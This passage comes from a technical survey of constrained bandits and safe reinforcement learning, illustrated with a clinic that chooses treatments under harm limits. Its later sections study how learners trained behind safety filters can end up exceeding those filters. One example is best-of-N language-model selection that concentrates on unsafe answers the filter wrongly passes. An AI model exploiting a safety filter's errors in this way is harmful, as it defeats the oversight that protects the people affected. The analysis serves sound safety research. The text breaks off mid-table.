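Doing nothing always works as a fallback when the limit is a budget. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an advertiser in an online auction, who can always bid zero. When the limit is on harm to patients, doing nothing works only if untreated patients are safe enough. It does not work for a minimum requirement, such as a certain revenue per round.

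Most of the proofs also require Slater's condition, which holds when some mixture satisfies every limit with room to spare. The slack ρ is the most room a mixture can leave on all the limits at once. With limits of 0.05 on harm and 0.5 on cost, C leaves 0.04 on harm and 0.4 on cost, so ρ is 0.04. If the harm limit is lowered to 0.03, ρ falls to 0.02, and at 0.015 it falls to 0.005. At a harm limit of exactly 0.01, the clinic can still use C, but ρ is zero and Slater's condition fails.

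A learner makes mistakes, and without slack it can never make up for them. To offset one excess expected injury, the clinic needs 25 rounds of C when ρ is 0.04 and 200 rounds when ρ is 0.005. Slack also limits how high the prices have to go. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that prices adding up to at most 1/ρ are enough, which is 25 for the clinic at a harm limit of 0.05.

Limits that must hold in every round also require a known-safe option, which serves as the fallback. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study this case for reinforcement learning, where each episode can have several steps. A bandit is the special case with one step. They build on a rule that mixes the learner's proposed policy with the fallback, which it chooses with probability

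λ = max over the broken limits of (w − α) / (w − β)

Here α is the limit, w is an upper bound on what the proposed policy uses, and β is an upper bound on what the fallback uses. Suppose the clinic's proposed mixture has upper bounds of 0.08 on harm and 0.6 on cost, and C is the fallback. The harm limit requires C with probability at least 0.03/0.07, or 3/7, and the budget requires it with probability at least 0.1/0.5, or 1/5. The clinic uses the larger probability, 3/7, which lowers the bound on harm to exactly 0.05 and the bound on cost to about 0.39.

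A fallback may be safer than the learner knows. If the clinic knows only that C's harm rate is below 0.04, the known margin d is 0.01, although ρ is 0.04. Zuo and Stradi show that the existing method has regret of order √T/d, which is 100,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. Their new algorithm first searches safely for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, then uses it as the fallback. This lowers regret to order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), or 27,500, and they prove that no safe algorithm can have a better dependence on T, d and ρ.

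### Safe rounds that pay for unsafe ones

Suppose the clinic has an average harm limit of 0.05 and gives A to 40 patients and then C to 60. The average harm rate is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.046, which is within the limit. But the first 40 patients received a treatment with a harm rate twice that limit.

Signed violation adds up the differences from the limit, including the negative ones. Each use of A adds 0.05 and each use of C subtracts 0.04, so the total is 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4. Positive violation counts each use of C as zero, so the total is 2.0.

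Now suppose the clinic gives every patient A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. The expected counts are still 40 patients on A and 4.6 injuries. But if we measure positive violation on the probabilities, it is now zero, because the mixture's harm rate is 0.046 in every round.

Much of the literature measures positive violation this way because measuring it on the options actually drawn would make even the best mixture accumulate violation in proportion to the number of rounds, as Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*. In the clinic's best mixture under the two average limits, for example, each use of A would add 0.05 to the violation.

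When the limit applies to probabilities, the clinic cannot give A to the first 40 patients and make up for it later, because each patient's risk before the draw must be within the limit. But the limit does not protect patients once the draw has assigned them A; that requires a per-choice limit. It also does not guarantee the average for a particular group. In about 18% of groups of 100, at least 45 patients would receive A, which pushes the average harm rate of the treatments given above 0.05.

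A mixture can also meet the limit and still be a bad choice. This mixture earns 0.44 per round, while B alone earns 0.50 with less than half the harm.

### Choosing between lost reward and violation

A learner that is still estimating its options must choose which kind of error to risk, and minimum-revenue limits make this choice explicit. Ben Yahmed and colleagues consider a film platform that must earn a minimum amount for each content provider, averaged over all types of users.

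Suppose three providers' films have the same average rewards as A, B and C (0.8, 0.5 and 0.2), and each provider must earn an average of at least 0.1 per round. The platform must then show A at least 12.5% of the time, B 20% and C 50%. Giving the remaining 17.5% to A yields an average total reward of 0.44 per round. If the minimum were 0.15, the required shares would add up to about 124%, so no policy could meet it.

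Now suppose the platform is unsure about C, and the confidence interval for its reward runs from 0.15 to 0.25.

| Assumed reward of C | Share of C | Total reward | C's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (optimistic) | 40% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 (true) | 50% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 (pessimistic) | 67% | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The optimistic platform earns more than the best permitted policy, but C falls 0.02 per round short of its minimum. The pessimistic platform meets every minimum but loses 0.10 per round.

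Ben Yahmed and colleagues give an optimistic algorithm and a pessimistic one. The optimistic algorithm's regret grows only like a power of log T, while its violation grows like √T. The pessimistic algorithm reverses these rates but also needs slack. They count only the positive part of both regret and violation, so good rounds cannot offset bad ones. Their lower bound shows that this dependence on T is close to the best possible in general.

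When all users are of one type, an algorithm can do even better and keep either regret or violation below a constant. Every provider's films must appear a fixed share of the time anyway, so the platform learns about them without giving up extra reward. When there are several types of users, the best policy may never show a provider's films to some types, so learning how those users would react again means giving up reward.

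### When the limits themselves can change

The results so far assume that each option's average cost and harm stay the same. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu prove in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (2009) that if costs and harms can change in any way, no learner can always match the best fixed mixture of options in hindsight while also keeping to a limit on average.

The proof uses a small game in which the learner must choose between a bold option and a cautious one without knowing whether the round will be good or bad. The learner must end up within the limit on average.

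| Option | Reward in good rounds | Reward in bad rounds | Distance from limit in good rounds | Distance from limit in bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Cautious | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If at most half the rounds are bad, the best fixed plan is to be bold every time, which earns 1 per round. If all the rounds are bad, the learner can be bold only half the time, and its average reward is zero.

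An opponent can exploit this difference. It makes every round bad until the learner has been bold in at most three-quarters of the rounds so far. The learner must eventually reach that point, because staying above three-quarters through endless bad rounds would break the limit. The opponent then produces as many good rounds as it just produced bad ones, and starts again.

At the end of each cycle, half of all the rounds have been bad, so the best plan in hindsight would have earned 1 per round. The learner has been bold in at most 7/8 of the rounds and has earned at most 7/8 per round. It had to be cautious when it chose, but the good rounds that came later made that caution unnecessary.

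Mannor and colleagues also show that the learner's guarantee per round in this game is 1 minus the fraction of bad rounds. If half the rounds are bad, the guarantee is 0.5 per round, compared with 1 in hindsight. They prove that no higher guarantee of this kind is possible with a single limit.

The difficulty comes from changes in the limits, not in the rewards. Castiglioni and colleagues show that if each option's average cost and harm stay fixed and there is enough slack, regret and violation can both be of order √T even when the rewards change arbitrarily. Regret grew in proportion to T in the spend-or-save example, where costs were also fixed, because the benchmark was stronger. The comparison policy there could spend the whole budget in the first half and stop, earning 250. Here it must use one mixture that stays within the budget over the whole run, which would earn only 125 in that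 example.

Another response is to compare the learner with a more restricted policy. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a comparison policy that must meet the budget over every window of a given length, so it cannot exceed the limit for a long time and make up for it much later.

### Guaranteeing a fraction of the best reward

"Best-of-both-worlds" algorithms aim for two guarantees without knowing which situation they are in. If the limits are stable, the learner should nearly match the best permitted mixture. If the limits change arbitrarily, it should still keep violation low and earn at least a fixed fraction of the best reward. For general limits, that fraction is

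ρ / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is now the slack that the safe option or mixture keeps in every round.

The formula has a simple explanation. Suppose any other policy can exceed a limit by at most 1 per round. A learner that follows the other policy with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the safe one otherwise has an expected excess of at most

ρ/(1 + ρ) · 1 − 1/(1 + ρ) · ρ = 0

It therefore meets the limits in every round, whatever happens, and earns at least that fraction of the other policy's reward.

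With ρ at 0.04, the fraction is 1/26, almost the same as the one round in 25 in which the clinic could give an untested treatment under an average limit. If harm rates can change at any time, every treatment except the safe one is in effect always untested, because past results are no guarantee of what will happen to the next patient.

With only a budget limit, the fraction is much higher. Castiglioni and colleagues find that, after rescaling the costs, it equals the budget per round, which is 1/2 for the clinic. Adding the harm limit reduces the guarantee from 1/2 to 1/26. If the best treatment earned 0.8 per round, the learner would be guaranteed only about 0.03, less than the 0.20 that C normally earns. The guarantee is useful mainly when C's reward could also collapse.

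Castiglioni and colleagues gave the first algorithm with both guarantees for general limits. The algorithm starts with a penalty for violating each limit. If violation grows to about what the remaining rounds could offset, it enters a recovery phase, in which it ignores reward and only reduces violation. If the rewards and limits are stable, it will almost certainly never enter this phase.

To time the recovery phase, the algorithm needs a lower bound on the slack ρ. When limits are stable, it can estimate one in about √T rounds. When they change, the early rounds may have plenty of slack that later disappears. The bound must also be at least 2/T^(1/4) for the √T guarantees to apply. With a slack of 0.04, this requires at least 6.25 million rounds. With fewer rounds, the proof still covers stable limits, but regret and violation can both grow like T^(3/4).

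Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, remove the need to know ρ. They first show how ordinary price-based methods can fail, using an example with 900 rounds and three options. The first option is safe and always earns nothing. The second earns 1 only in the first 300 rounds, and the third earns 1 only in the next 300. In the last 300 rounds, the second and third options both earn nothing and exceed the limit by 1.

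A learner that switches at the right time earns 600 over the first 600 rounds, while always choosing the best single option earns 300. Ordinary regret compares totals over the whole run, so this lead can offset many bad choices in the last 300 rounds. The learner can keep breaking the limit and still have no regret overall.

They solve this by using algorithms that have low regret over every stretch of rounds, including the last 300. The prices then stay below a multiple of 1/ρ without a preset cap. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a fraction better than ρ/(1 + ρ) while violation grows more slowly than T. Not knowing ρ adds a large error term, of order (m²/ρ²)·√(KT) for m limits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the clinic would need about 19 million rounds before this term fell below the maximum possible reward.

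The alternative is to intersect estimated feasible sets instead of using prices. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, do this in four steps each round:

1. For each limit, estimate how far every option is from it, and subtract a margin for uncertainty.
2. Find the mixtures that meet the limit according to these optimistic estimates.
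3. Keep only the mixtures that meet every limit.
4. Update the previous mixture using the latest reward, move it to the nearest point in the remaining set, and draw an option from it.

The estimates must work whether the limits are stable or changing. A plain average is best for stable limits but reacts too slowly when they change, as when the manufacturing fault raised B's harm rate. The algorithm therefore uses a plain average while violation is low and gives recent results more weight if violation rises.

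This method needs no slack when the limits are stable. The number of limits also matters less, since it does not affect the regret bound and appears in the violation bound only inside a logarithm.

| Method | Regret, stable limits | Violation, stable limits | Needs to know ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices with a recovery phase | √T/ρ | √T/ρ | Only if limits change |
| Prices with low regret on every stretch | (m²/ρ²)·√(KT) | (m²/ρ)·√(KT) | No |
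| Intersected sets | √(KT) | √(KT·log m) | No |

Even the bounds in the last row guarantee little about harm unless the number of rounds is very large. For three treatments, two limits, a million rounds and 95% confidence, the full formulas give bounds of about 15,000 for regret, or 3% of the best reward, and about 549,000 for violation. Always using A would exceed the harm limit by 50,000 and the budget by 500,000, so the theorem does not rule out always using A. The bound on excess harm falls below the excess from always using A only after more than 150 million rounds. The algorithm may do far better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

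Bernasconi and colleagues bound the positive violation of the mixtures when the limits are stable, so the learner cannot keep alternating between very safe and very unsafe mixtures. When the limits change, they bound only signed violation.

### When the limits change only a little

A guarantee of 1/26 is disproportionately low when the change is small, such as one faulty batch of a drug. The bounds of Stradi and colleagues instead worsen gradually as the amount of change, C, grows. For each limit, they take the fixed set of values that best fits the whole run and add up how far the true averages are from it, over all options and rounds. C is the largest of these totals.

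Suppose a faulty batch raises B's harm rate from 0.02 to 0.08 for 100 of a million patients. C is then 100 × 0.06 = 6. If the fault affected half the patients, C would be 30,000. In the worst case, C is proportional to T and the bounds guarantee nothing, as the impossibility result implies.

| What the learner sees | Regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|
| Results of every option | √T + C | √T + C |
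| Reward of the chosen option, costs and harms of all | √T + C | √T + C |
| Results of the chosen option only | √T + C√T | √T + C |

These bounds omit constants and logarithms, and the second term of each regret bound also contains a factor of 1/ρ. Violation is again measured on probabilities, and arbitrary changes in the rewards don't make the bounds worse.

The clinic sees only the results of the treatment it gives, so the last row applies. With C = 6, ρ = 0.04 and a million rounds, the faulty batch adds (2C/ρ)·√T = 300,000 to the regret bound, more than half of what the best mixture would earn. If the clinic could see what every treatment would have done, the batch would add about 6,000.

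The difference arises because misleading results distort an estimate more when an option has few records. If the clinic had tried B only 20 times and ten of those patients received the faulty drug, the estimated harm rate would be badly wrong. The faulty batch would barely change the estimate if B's result were known for every patient. The algorithm therefore first uses each option about √T times, whether or not it is safe, and then restricts itself to mixtures that appear to meet the limits.

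A longer trial can help. If the clinic uses each treatment T^(2/3) = 10,000 times, the trial adds 30,000 to the regret bound, and the term for the faulty batch falls from 300,000 to 30,000. But the trial also adds 30,000 to the violation bound, because it includes 10,000 uses of A. To choose the right length, the clinic would need some idea of how much the limits will change.

If the algorithm were given the exact value of C, it could add C/n to the margin for an option with n records. Regret and violation would then both be of order √T + C, even with results for only the chosen option. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra regret is unavoidable when C is unknown and rewards can change arbitrarily, but nobody has proved it.

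## Simulations of learners trained behind a filter

A filter changes which treatments patients receive, so it changes the data the learner trains on. If this distorts what the learner learns, people may not notice while the filter works, because it corrects every bad proposal. In a simulation, researchers can switch the filter off and see what the learner does, which no clinic could responsibly try on patients.

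Most of these simulations come from reinforcement learning, where choices have lasting effects, and the learners are neural networks. Some of the distortions occur only in a network that shares what it learns between situations, so they would not appear in a bandit with three separate treatments. Others would appear in the clinic too.

### Learning with a mask

One common way to train a softmax policy, which turns a score for each option into probabilities, is the policy gradient. After each round, it changes the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward:

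change in score(j) = step · reward · (1[j picked] − p(j))

Here 1[j picked] is 1 if the learner picked option j and 0 otherwise, and p(j) is the probability of selecting option j.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four options, equal scores and a reward of 1. If the learner picks the first option, the four scores change in the proportions 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. To mask the third option, the software replaces its score with a large negative number before computing the probabilities, which become 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 1/3. Picking the first option then changes the scores in the proportions 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The masked option's stored score doesn't change because it no longer affects any probability. Huang and Ontañón prove that these changes are the correct gradient for the masked policy.

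The same thing happens in a bandit. Suppose the clinic masks A and all three scores start equal. As the learner shifts toward B, B's score rises and C's falls by the same amount, while A's doesn't change. When the learner is giving B to 95% of patients, removing the mask would give A to 18% of them, B to 78% and C to 4%. A's 18% comes entirely from its starting score.

Some software chooses an option using the masked probabilities but updates the scores with the unmasked ones. In the clinic, every rewarded use of B or C would lower A's score, although no patient had taken A. If the clinic recorded outcomes as losses, the same error would raise A's score. Huang and Ontañón found that software with this error often earned high rewards, but its policy changed much more abruptly between updates. On their largest map, it needed 49% of the training time to reach the target reward, compared with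 18% for correct masking.

Huang and Ontañón tested masking in a strategy game where the learner sends workers to collect resources. It must first pick a square containing a unit it can command, and usually only two squares qualify, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. Masked learners scored an average of 40 per game on every map. Learners that were instead penalized for each invalid choice could also reach 40 on the smallest map, with the right penalty, but never averaged more than 1 on the larger ones. When they removed the mask after training, the masked learners' average fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest.

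### Suppressing options that are allowed

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trace the poor performance of learners without a mask to parameters that the network shares between situations. In a dungeon game, "descend" works only on a staircase. The learner starts out in places without stairs, where descending achieves nothing, so each update lowers the action's score. The same network computes the scores everywhere, so "descend" also becomes less likely on staircases the learner has not reached yet.

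For a simplified network, they prove that when the learner first reaches a staircase, the probability of "descend" is at most

e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of options and K is the total downward push that has carried over from other places. The proof assumes that all options start out equally likely and that an invalid option is always worse than some valid one. It also requires the network to represent the staircase much as it represents the places already visited.

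In the game Craftax, which has 43 options, the learner's probability of descending when on a staircase started at 0.023 and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In a second game, the probability of opening a door when next to one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

A bonus for random behaviour, the usual remedy for lost exploration, doesn't prevent this suppression. Zabounidis and colleagues explain in the published version that the bonus counteracts it only once the learner has reached the staircase and the probability is already small.

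The unmasked learner mostly recovered. With the largest network, its final average reward in Craftax was 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked learner, and in a simpler version of the game it finished slightly ahead. Suppression therefore slowed its learning a great deal but had relatively little effect on its final reward.

This mechanism does not require choices to affect later situations, so it could also occur in a bandit with context. Suppose the filter forbids A only for patients with weak kidneys, and the clinic trains its learner with penalties instead of a mask. If the first few hundred patients all have weak kidneys, the learner may learn to avoid A for everyone. With three treatments and K = 5, the first patient with healthy kidneys would have at most a 0.2% chance of receiving A. A learner with separate estimates for each type of patient would not have this problem.

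Masking avoids the suppression, but the learner never has to work out which options are valid. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask after training, the Craftax reward fell from 45.6 to −0.9. They then trained the network to predict which options are valid while it learned to choose among them. This raised the reward to 48.8 with the true mask, but replacing that mask with the learned one lowered it by 11%, to 43.2. They report a 2% drop because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the reward of the learner that never had a mask. With simpler networks, switching to the learned mask lowered the reward much less, from 28.7 to 28.6 in one case.

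The learned predictions were about 99% accurate. A wrong prediction usually wastes a move in a game, but in the clinic it could lead to a patient receiving a forbidden treatment, so a learned mask is a poor substitute for a safety filter.

### Which option gets the credit

A mask prevents the learner from ever proposing A. If the software uses a replacement filter instead, the learner may propose A while the patient receives B, and the software has to record the resulting reward under either A or B.

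| Proposed | Given | Mean reward | Credit to the proposal | Credit to the treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.5 | A | B |
| B | B | 0.5 | B | B |
| C | C | 0.2 | C | C |

If the learner credits the reward to the option it proposed, A and B both appear to earn 0.5, so it may propose A as often as B. Patients are then safe only while the filter works. If the filter failed while the learner was proposing each option half the time, the average harm rate would rise from 0.02 to 0.06.

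The harm records have the same problem. Because injuries are credited to proposals, A appears to have a harm rate of 0.02, which is really B's rate. If the filter estimates harm from those records, its estimate for A will eventually fall within the limit and it will let A through.

Crediting each outcome to the treatment the patient actually received removes this false evidence. A then has no record, and a learner that picks the best recorded average proposes B on its own. A learner that explores may still propose A. Under UCB1, an option with no tries always has the highest bound, so the learner would propose A in every round, every patient would receive B, and nobody would ever try C. Under Thompson sampling, A's draws would stay spread evenly between 0 and 1. About half of them would beat B's draws, which cluster around 0.5, so the learner would keep proposing A about half the time. This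 gives the clinic another reason to remove A from the list before the learner compares options.

Crediting each reward to the treatment given can mislead the learner when the filter uses information that the learner lacks. Suppose half the patients have weak kidneys, and only the filter knows which. Treatment B's average reward is 0.6 for patients with healthy kidneys and 0.4 for those with weak ones. Treatment A's is 0.55 for patients with healthy kidneys, and the filter replaces A with B for everyone else. If the learner proposes each treatment half the time, the rewards credited to A average 0.55, because only patients with healthy kidneys receive it. The rewards credited to B average 0.47, because they include those from all the patients with weak kidneys. A looks better, although B is better for every patient who could receive either. Crediting each reward to the treatment proposed gives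 averages of 0.475 for A and 0.5 for B, which correctly ranks B higher.

Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, study the same choice when patients ignore medical advice. They show that crediting the recommended treatment preserves the usual regret bounds. Crediting the treatment the patient took can speed up learning, but it can also make a harmful treatment look good if healthier people are more likely to take it.

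The method runs one learner for each of the two ways of assigning credit, plus a third that uses only the cases where the treatment matched the recommendation. A fourth learner chooses among these three. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, the best version of this method saved 9.2 more patients than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best method that ignored compliance.

### Proposals the learner cannot tell apart

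The tie between A and B is an example of action aliasing, where several forbidden proposals lead to the same permitted act and so earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, which studies the effect in projection filters.

Suppose the learner picks a dose of A, with C making up the rest, and the filter cuts any dose above 40% to 40%, the nearest permitted dose. Proposals of 60%, 80% and 100% all give the patient a 40% dose, with an expected reward of 0.44. The highest permitted dose is also the best here, so aliasing does not reduce the reward while the filter is on. But if the reward peaked at a dose of 30%, a learner that proposed 80% and tested small changes around it would get the same expected reward from 78% and 82%, so these tests would not direct it towards 30%.

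Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building such a filter into training. The first treats the filter as part of the environment. The learner proposes a dose and estimates how well that proposal will turn out, and an accurate estimate is the same for every proposal above 40%. The second makes the filter the last step of the policy, and the software calculates how much a small change in the proposal would change the final dose. For proposals above 40%, that change is exactly zero.

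Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether or not the filter is part of the environment. For learners that randomise and estimate only the value of the situation, not of each option, the updates are also identical. The two versions differ for learners that always make the same choice in a given situation, which they tested on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. The other version was slightly ahead on the pendulum, but putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on the remaining three tasks, probably because a learned estimate is never perfectly flat, so its errors can leave the learner some slope to follow.

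The usual remedy is to charge the learner for each correction:

penalty = w · (proposed dose − permitted dose)²

With w = 1, proposals of 60%, 80% and 100% incur penalties of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, so the learner has a reason to lower its dose. Once it proposes a permitted dose, the penalty is zero and it learns from the ordinary reward alone. An even simpler penalty works for the replacement filter: subtracting 0.05 whenever B replaces A makes proposing A worth 0.45 and proposing B worth 0.50, which breaks the tie. The clinic loses no reward in the end, because the learner can propose B itself. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* also found that penalising each correction improved training.

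When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty on the reward cannot restore the missing slope. Markgraf and colleagues instead apply the penalty directly to the unfiltered proposal, either for the current step alone or through a separate estimate of all future penalties. In every task, at least one of these versions matched or beat penalties with the filter in the environment, but both versions took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Too large a penalty weight badly hurt the pendulum learner when the filter was in the environment. Every remedy slightly reduced the randomising learner's reward in the navigation task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles.

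Another approach is to squeeze all proposals into the permitted range. The "ray mask" in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) does this by moving each proposal towards the centre of the permitted set. With a 40% cap, proposals of 60%, 80% and 100% become doses of 30%, 35% and 40%, so the learner can tell them apart. But the learner also depends more on the mask, because it now has to propose 100% to give the best permitted dose.

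### What a learner can still achieve

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that training behind a filter need not reduce the reward a learner eventually reaches. The filter has to meet two conditions:

1. It replaces every unsafe choice with a safe one.
2. It leaves every safe choice alone.

In the clinic, proposing A, B or C behind the filter earns 0.5, 0.5 or 0.2. Every proposal ends in a permitted treatment, so none can earn more than the best permitted treatment, and the learner can always get that treatment by proposing it. So as long as the rule forbids A, the best reward is 0.5 with or without the filter. Oh and colleagues prove the same for choices with lasting effects. A policy that comes within ε of the best reward behind the filter is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in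 place when people use the policy.

They define safety as a zero chance of failure. None of the three treatments meets that definition, but the argument also applies to a fixed list of permitted treatments.

The second condition is hard to meet. If the clinic cannot yet show that B is safe, a cautious filter blocks it too, and the best achievable reward falls to 0.2. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller loss of this kind in a simulated warehouse, where a standard reordering rule served as a mask, limiting how much the learner could order. When lost sales were cheap and delivery times varied, the average cost rose from 3.27 without the mask to 3.56 or 3.79 with it. When lost sales were four times as expensive, the same kinds of mask lowered the cost.

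Restrictions that go beyond safety can also help. In another of their tests, a company could switch off its air conditioning only three times a day to keep its electricity use below a limit. A learner that chose randomly between on and off would use up all three in about six of the day's 96 periods. The trained learners never succeeded without a mask. With one that allowed switching off only when forecast demand was very high, they succeeded every time with perfect forecasts and 34% of the time with the noisiest ones.

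Oh and colleagues tested their own approach on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything. One filter simulated each proposed move and allowed it only if the car could still come to a safe stop. Learners trained behind this filter had no safety violations in either task over five training runs. They earned at least as much reward as learners trained without a filter, and on the circle they learned faster. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations.

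The theorem is consistent with the work on aliasing. It concerns the best reward a learner can reach with the filter on, and it assumes a training method that would find the best policy in an ordinary problem. Aliasing can stop a method that relies on small improvements from reaching that reward. The theorem also does not determine what the learner will propose. "Always propose A" and "always propose B" are both optimal behind the filter, but without the filter the first has five times the harm rate of the second. A learner can end up proposing A because the two policies tie, without having any strategy for getting around the filter.

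### Removing the filter after training

A filter used in training cannot always be kept afterwards. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, train teams of robots to cross a shared space without colliding. Their filter needs every robot's position and intended move, and its computing time grows from 0.3 milliseconds for three robots to 16.9 milliseconds for twenty. They want each robot to operate without the filter, using only what it can sense nearby.

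A standard learner trained behind the filter collided in 98.3% of test episodes when the filter was removed. To avoid aliasing, a second learner was trained only on the moves the robots had actually made, which cut collisions to 8.0%. The remaining problem was a lack of data on near-collisions, which the filter had prevented during training.

They filled the gap by inventing near-collision situations, calculating what the filter would do in each, and training the learner to imitate it. No robot had to enter those situations. With this step, collisions fell to zero, even for the standard learner. The results differed more when they took policies trained with three robots and ran them with sixteen:

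| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 98.3% | 100% |
| Executed moves only | 8.0% | 100% |
| Standard learner and imitation | 0% | 13% |
| Executed moves and imitation | 0% | 7% |
| Imitation only | 0% | 2% |

Imitation alone was the safest with sixteen robots, but fewer of them reached their goals, 92.6% compared with 99.6% for the combined method.

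Across six settings with one or three robots, the combined method with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. An earlier method, which penalises interventions and rewards keeping a distance from obstacles, collided in up to 44% of episodes in the same settings. Each setting had 300 episodes, so the true collision rate in any one of them could still be as high as about 1%. Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance of collision for simple robot motion, but it holds only if the invented situations cover those the robots later meet.

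A clinic could use the same method for a filter that depends on kidney function. It could invent patient records, apply the filter to each, and train the learner to propose whatever the filter would allow. This exposes nobody to A and needs no outcome data. But the learner would copy any mistakes in the filter, and the training would not teach it how well A works.

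## Whether a learner works around its filter

A learner that maximises reward can exceed the harm limit its filter is meant to enforce in two ways. Even if it doesn't react to the filter, its search for reward can lead it to actions whose harm the filter underestimates. It can also learn from being overridden and change what it proposes. Both differ from offsetting risky rounds with cautious ones, which an average limit permits.

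### Picking out the filter's errors

Suppose the clinic considers 20 new treatments, each with a true harm rate of 0.08. It tries each one on 50 patients and permits it if it injures no more than 5% of them, which means at most two. The chance that a given treatment passes is the sum of the chances of zero, one and two injuries:

0.92⁵⁰ + 50 · 0.08 · 0.92⁴⁹ + 1,225 · 0.08² · 0.92⁴⁸ ≈ 0.015 + 0.067 + 0.143 ≈ 0.23

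On average four or five of the 20 pass, and at least one passes about 99% of the time.

If the clinic also has 20 safer treatments with a harm rate of 0.02, about 18 of them pass. If it picked at random from everything that passed, it would get a risky treatment about one time in five. But if the risky treatments have a reward of 0.8 and the safer ones 0.5, a learner that picks the highest reward ends up with a risky treatment about 99% of the time, even though it has learned nothing about the filter. If the risky treatments had a lower reward than the safer ones, the same learner would avoid them, and the filter's mistakes would do no damage.

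The treatments that pass also look safer than they are. The risky ones that pass injured an average of 1.6 patients out of 50, an apparent harm rate of 0.031. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes the same bias in language-model systems that modify themselves and keep a change if measured performance improves. If a change really lowers performance by e and the measurement error is normally distributed with standard deviation e, the change passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, the measurement overstates its effect by about 1.53e on average.

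The clinic therefore needs new patients to estimate the harm rate of a treatment that has passed the test. Repeating the test helps only partly. If every treatment must pass twice, on 50 different patients each time, the chance that at least one of the 20 risky treatments passes falls from 99% to 65%.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this problem in systems that generate N answers with a language model, discard those that a learned safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. In the paper's simplest simulation, 39% of candidate answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass anyway, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The unsafe answers that pass have a true reward of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the safe ones, but the errors in their learned reward are five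 times as large. With one candidate, 2.3% of returned answers are unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96% are unsafe, and the average true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random from the answers that pass keeps the unsafe share near 2.3%.

So the risky options don't have to pay more. They only have to look, now and then, as if they pay a great deal more. Wachi and colleagues prove that if a share ψ of candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer can, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at least

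1 − (1 − ψ)^N

When ψ is 1%, this probability is 63% for 100 candidates and 99% for 500. If the filter makes a tenth as many of these mistakes, it takes about ten times as many candidates to reach the same probability.

The results with real language models were milder. On 714 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256, as judged by a separate safety classifier. When Wachi and colleagues swapped in a different reward model but kept the same candidates and filter, the unsafe share fell to 6.8% instead of rising. With 256 candidates, an unsafe answer outscored every safe one in 11.7% of cases under the first reward model and 5.3% under the second. How much harm gets through therefore depends on how the reward ranks the filter's mistakes as well as on the filter's accuracy.

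The proposed remedy keeps some randomness in the choice among permitted answers, which limits how far the selection can concentrate on mistakes. It worked in the simulation, but with the second reward model 8.7% of the answers it returned were unsafe, compared with 6.8% when taking the top answer.

### Stricter tests for longer lists

The clinic's test was weak because it compared the observed harm rate with the limit and left no margin for chance variation. A confidence bound adds that margin, but with 20 separate bounds there are 20 chances for one to be wrong. In *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, Cai and Kandasamy (2025) therefore divide the permitted error probability among all the estimates. With K options, N limits and a total error probability of δ, each bound gets δ/(K(N + 1)), because each option has N estimates for the limits and one for the reward.

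For harm alone, a clinic that wants 95% confidence in all 20 treatments at once can allow each an error of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. For K treatments, the injury-free run in the earlier test grows from 59 uses to

n = ln(K/0.05) / (−ln 0.95), rounded up

| Treatments tested | Injury-free uses required of each | Chance that any passes, if all have a harm rate of 0.08 | Chance that a treatment like B passes |
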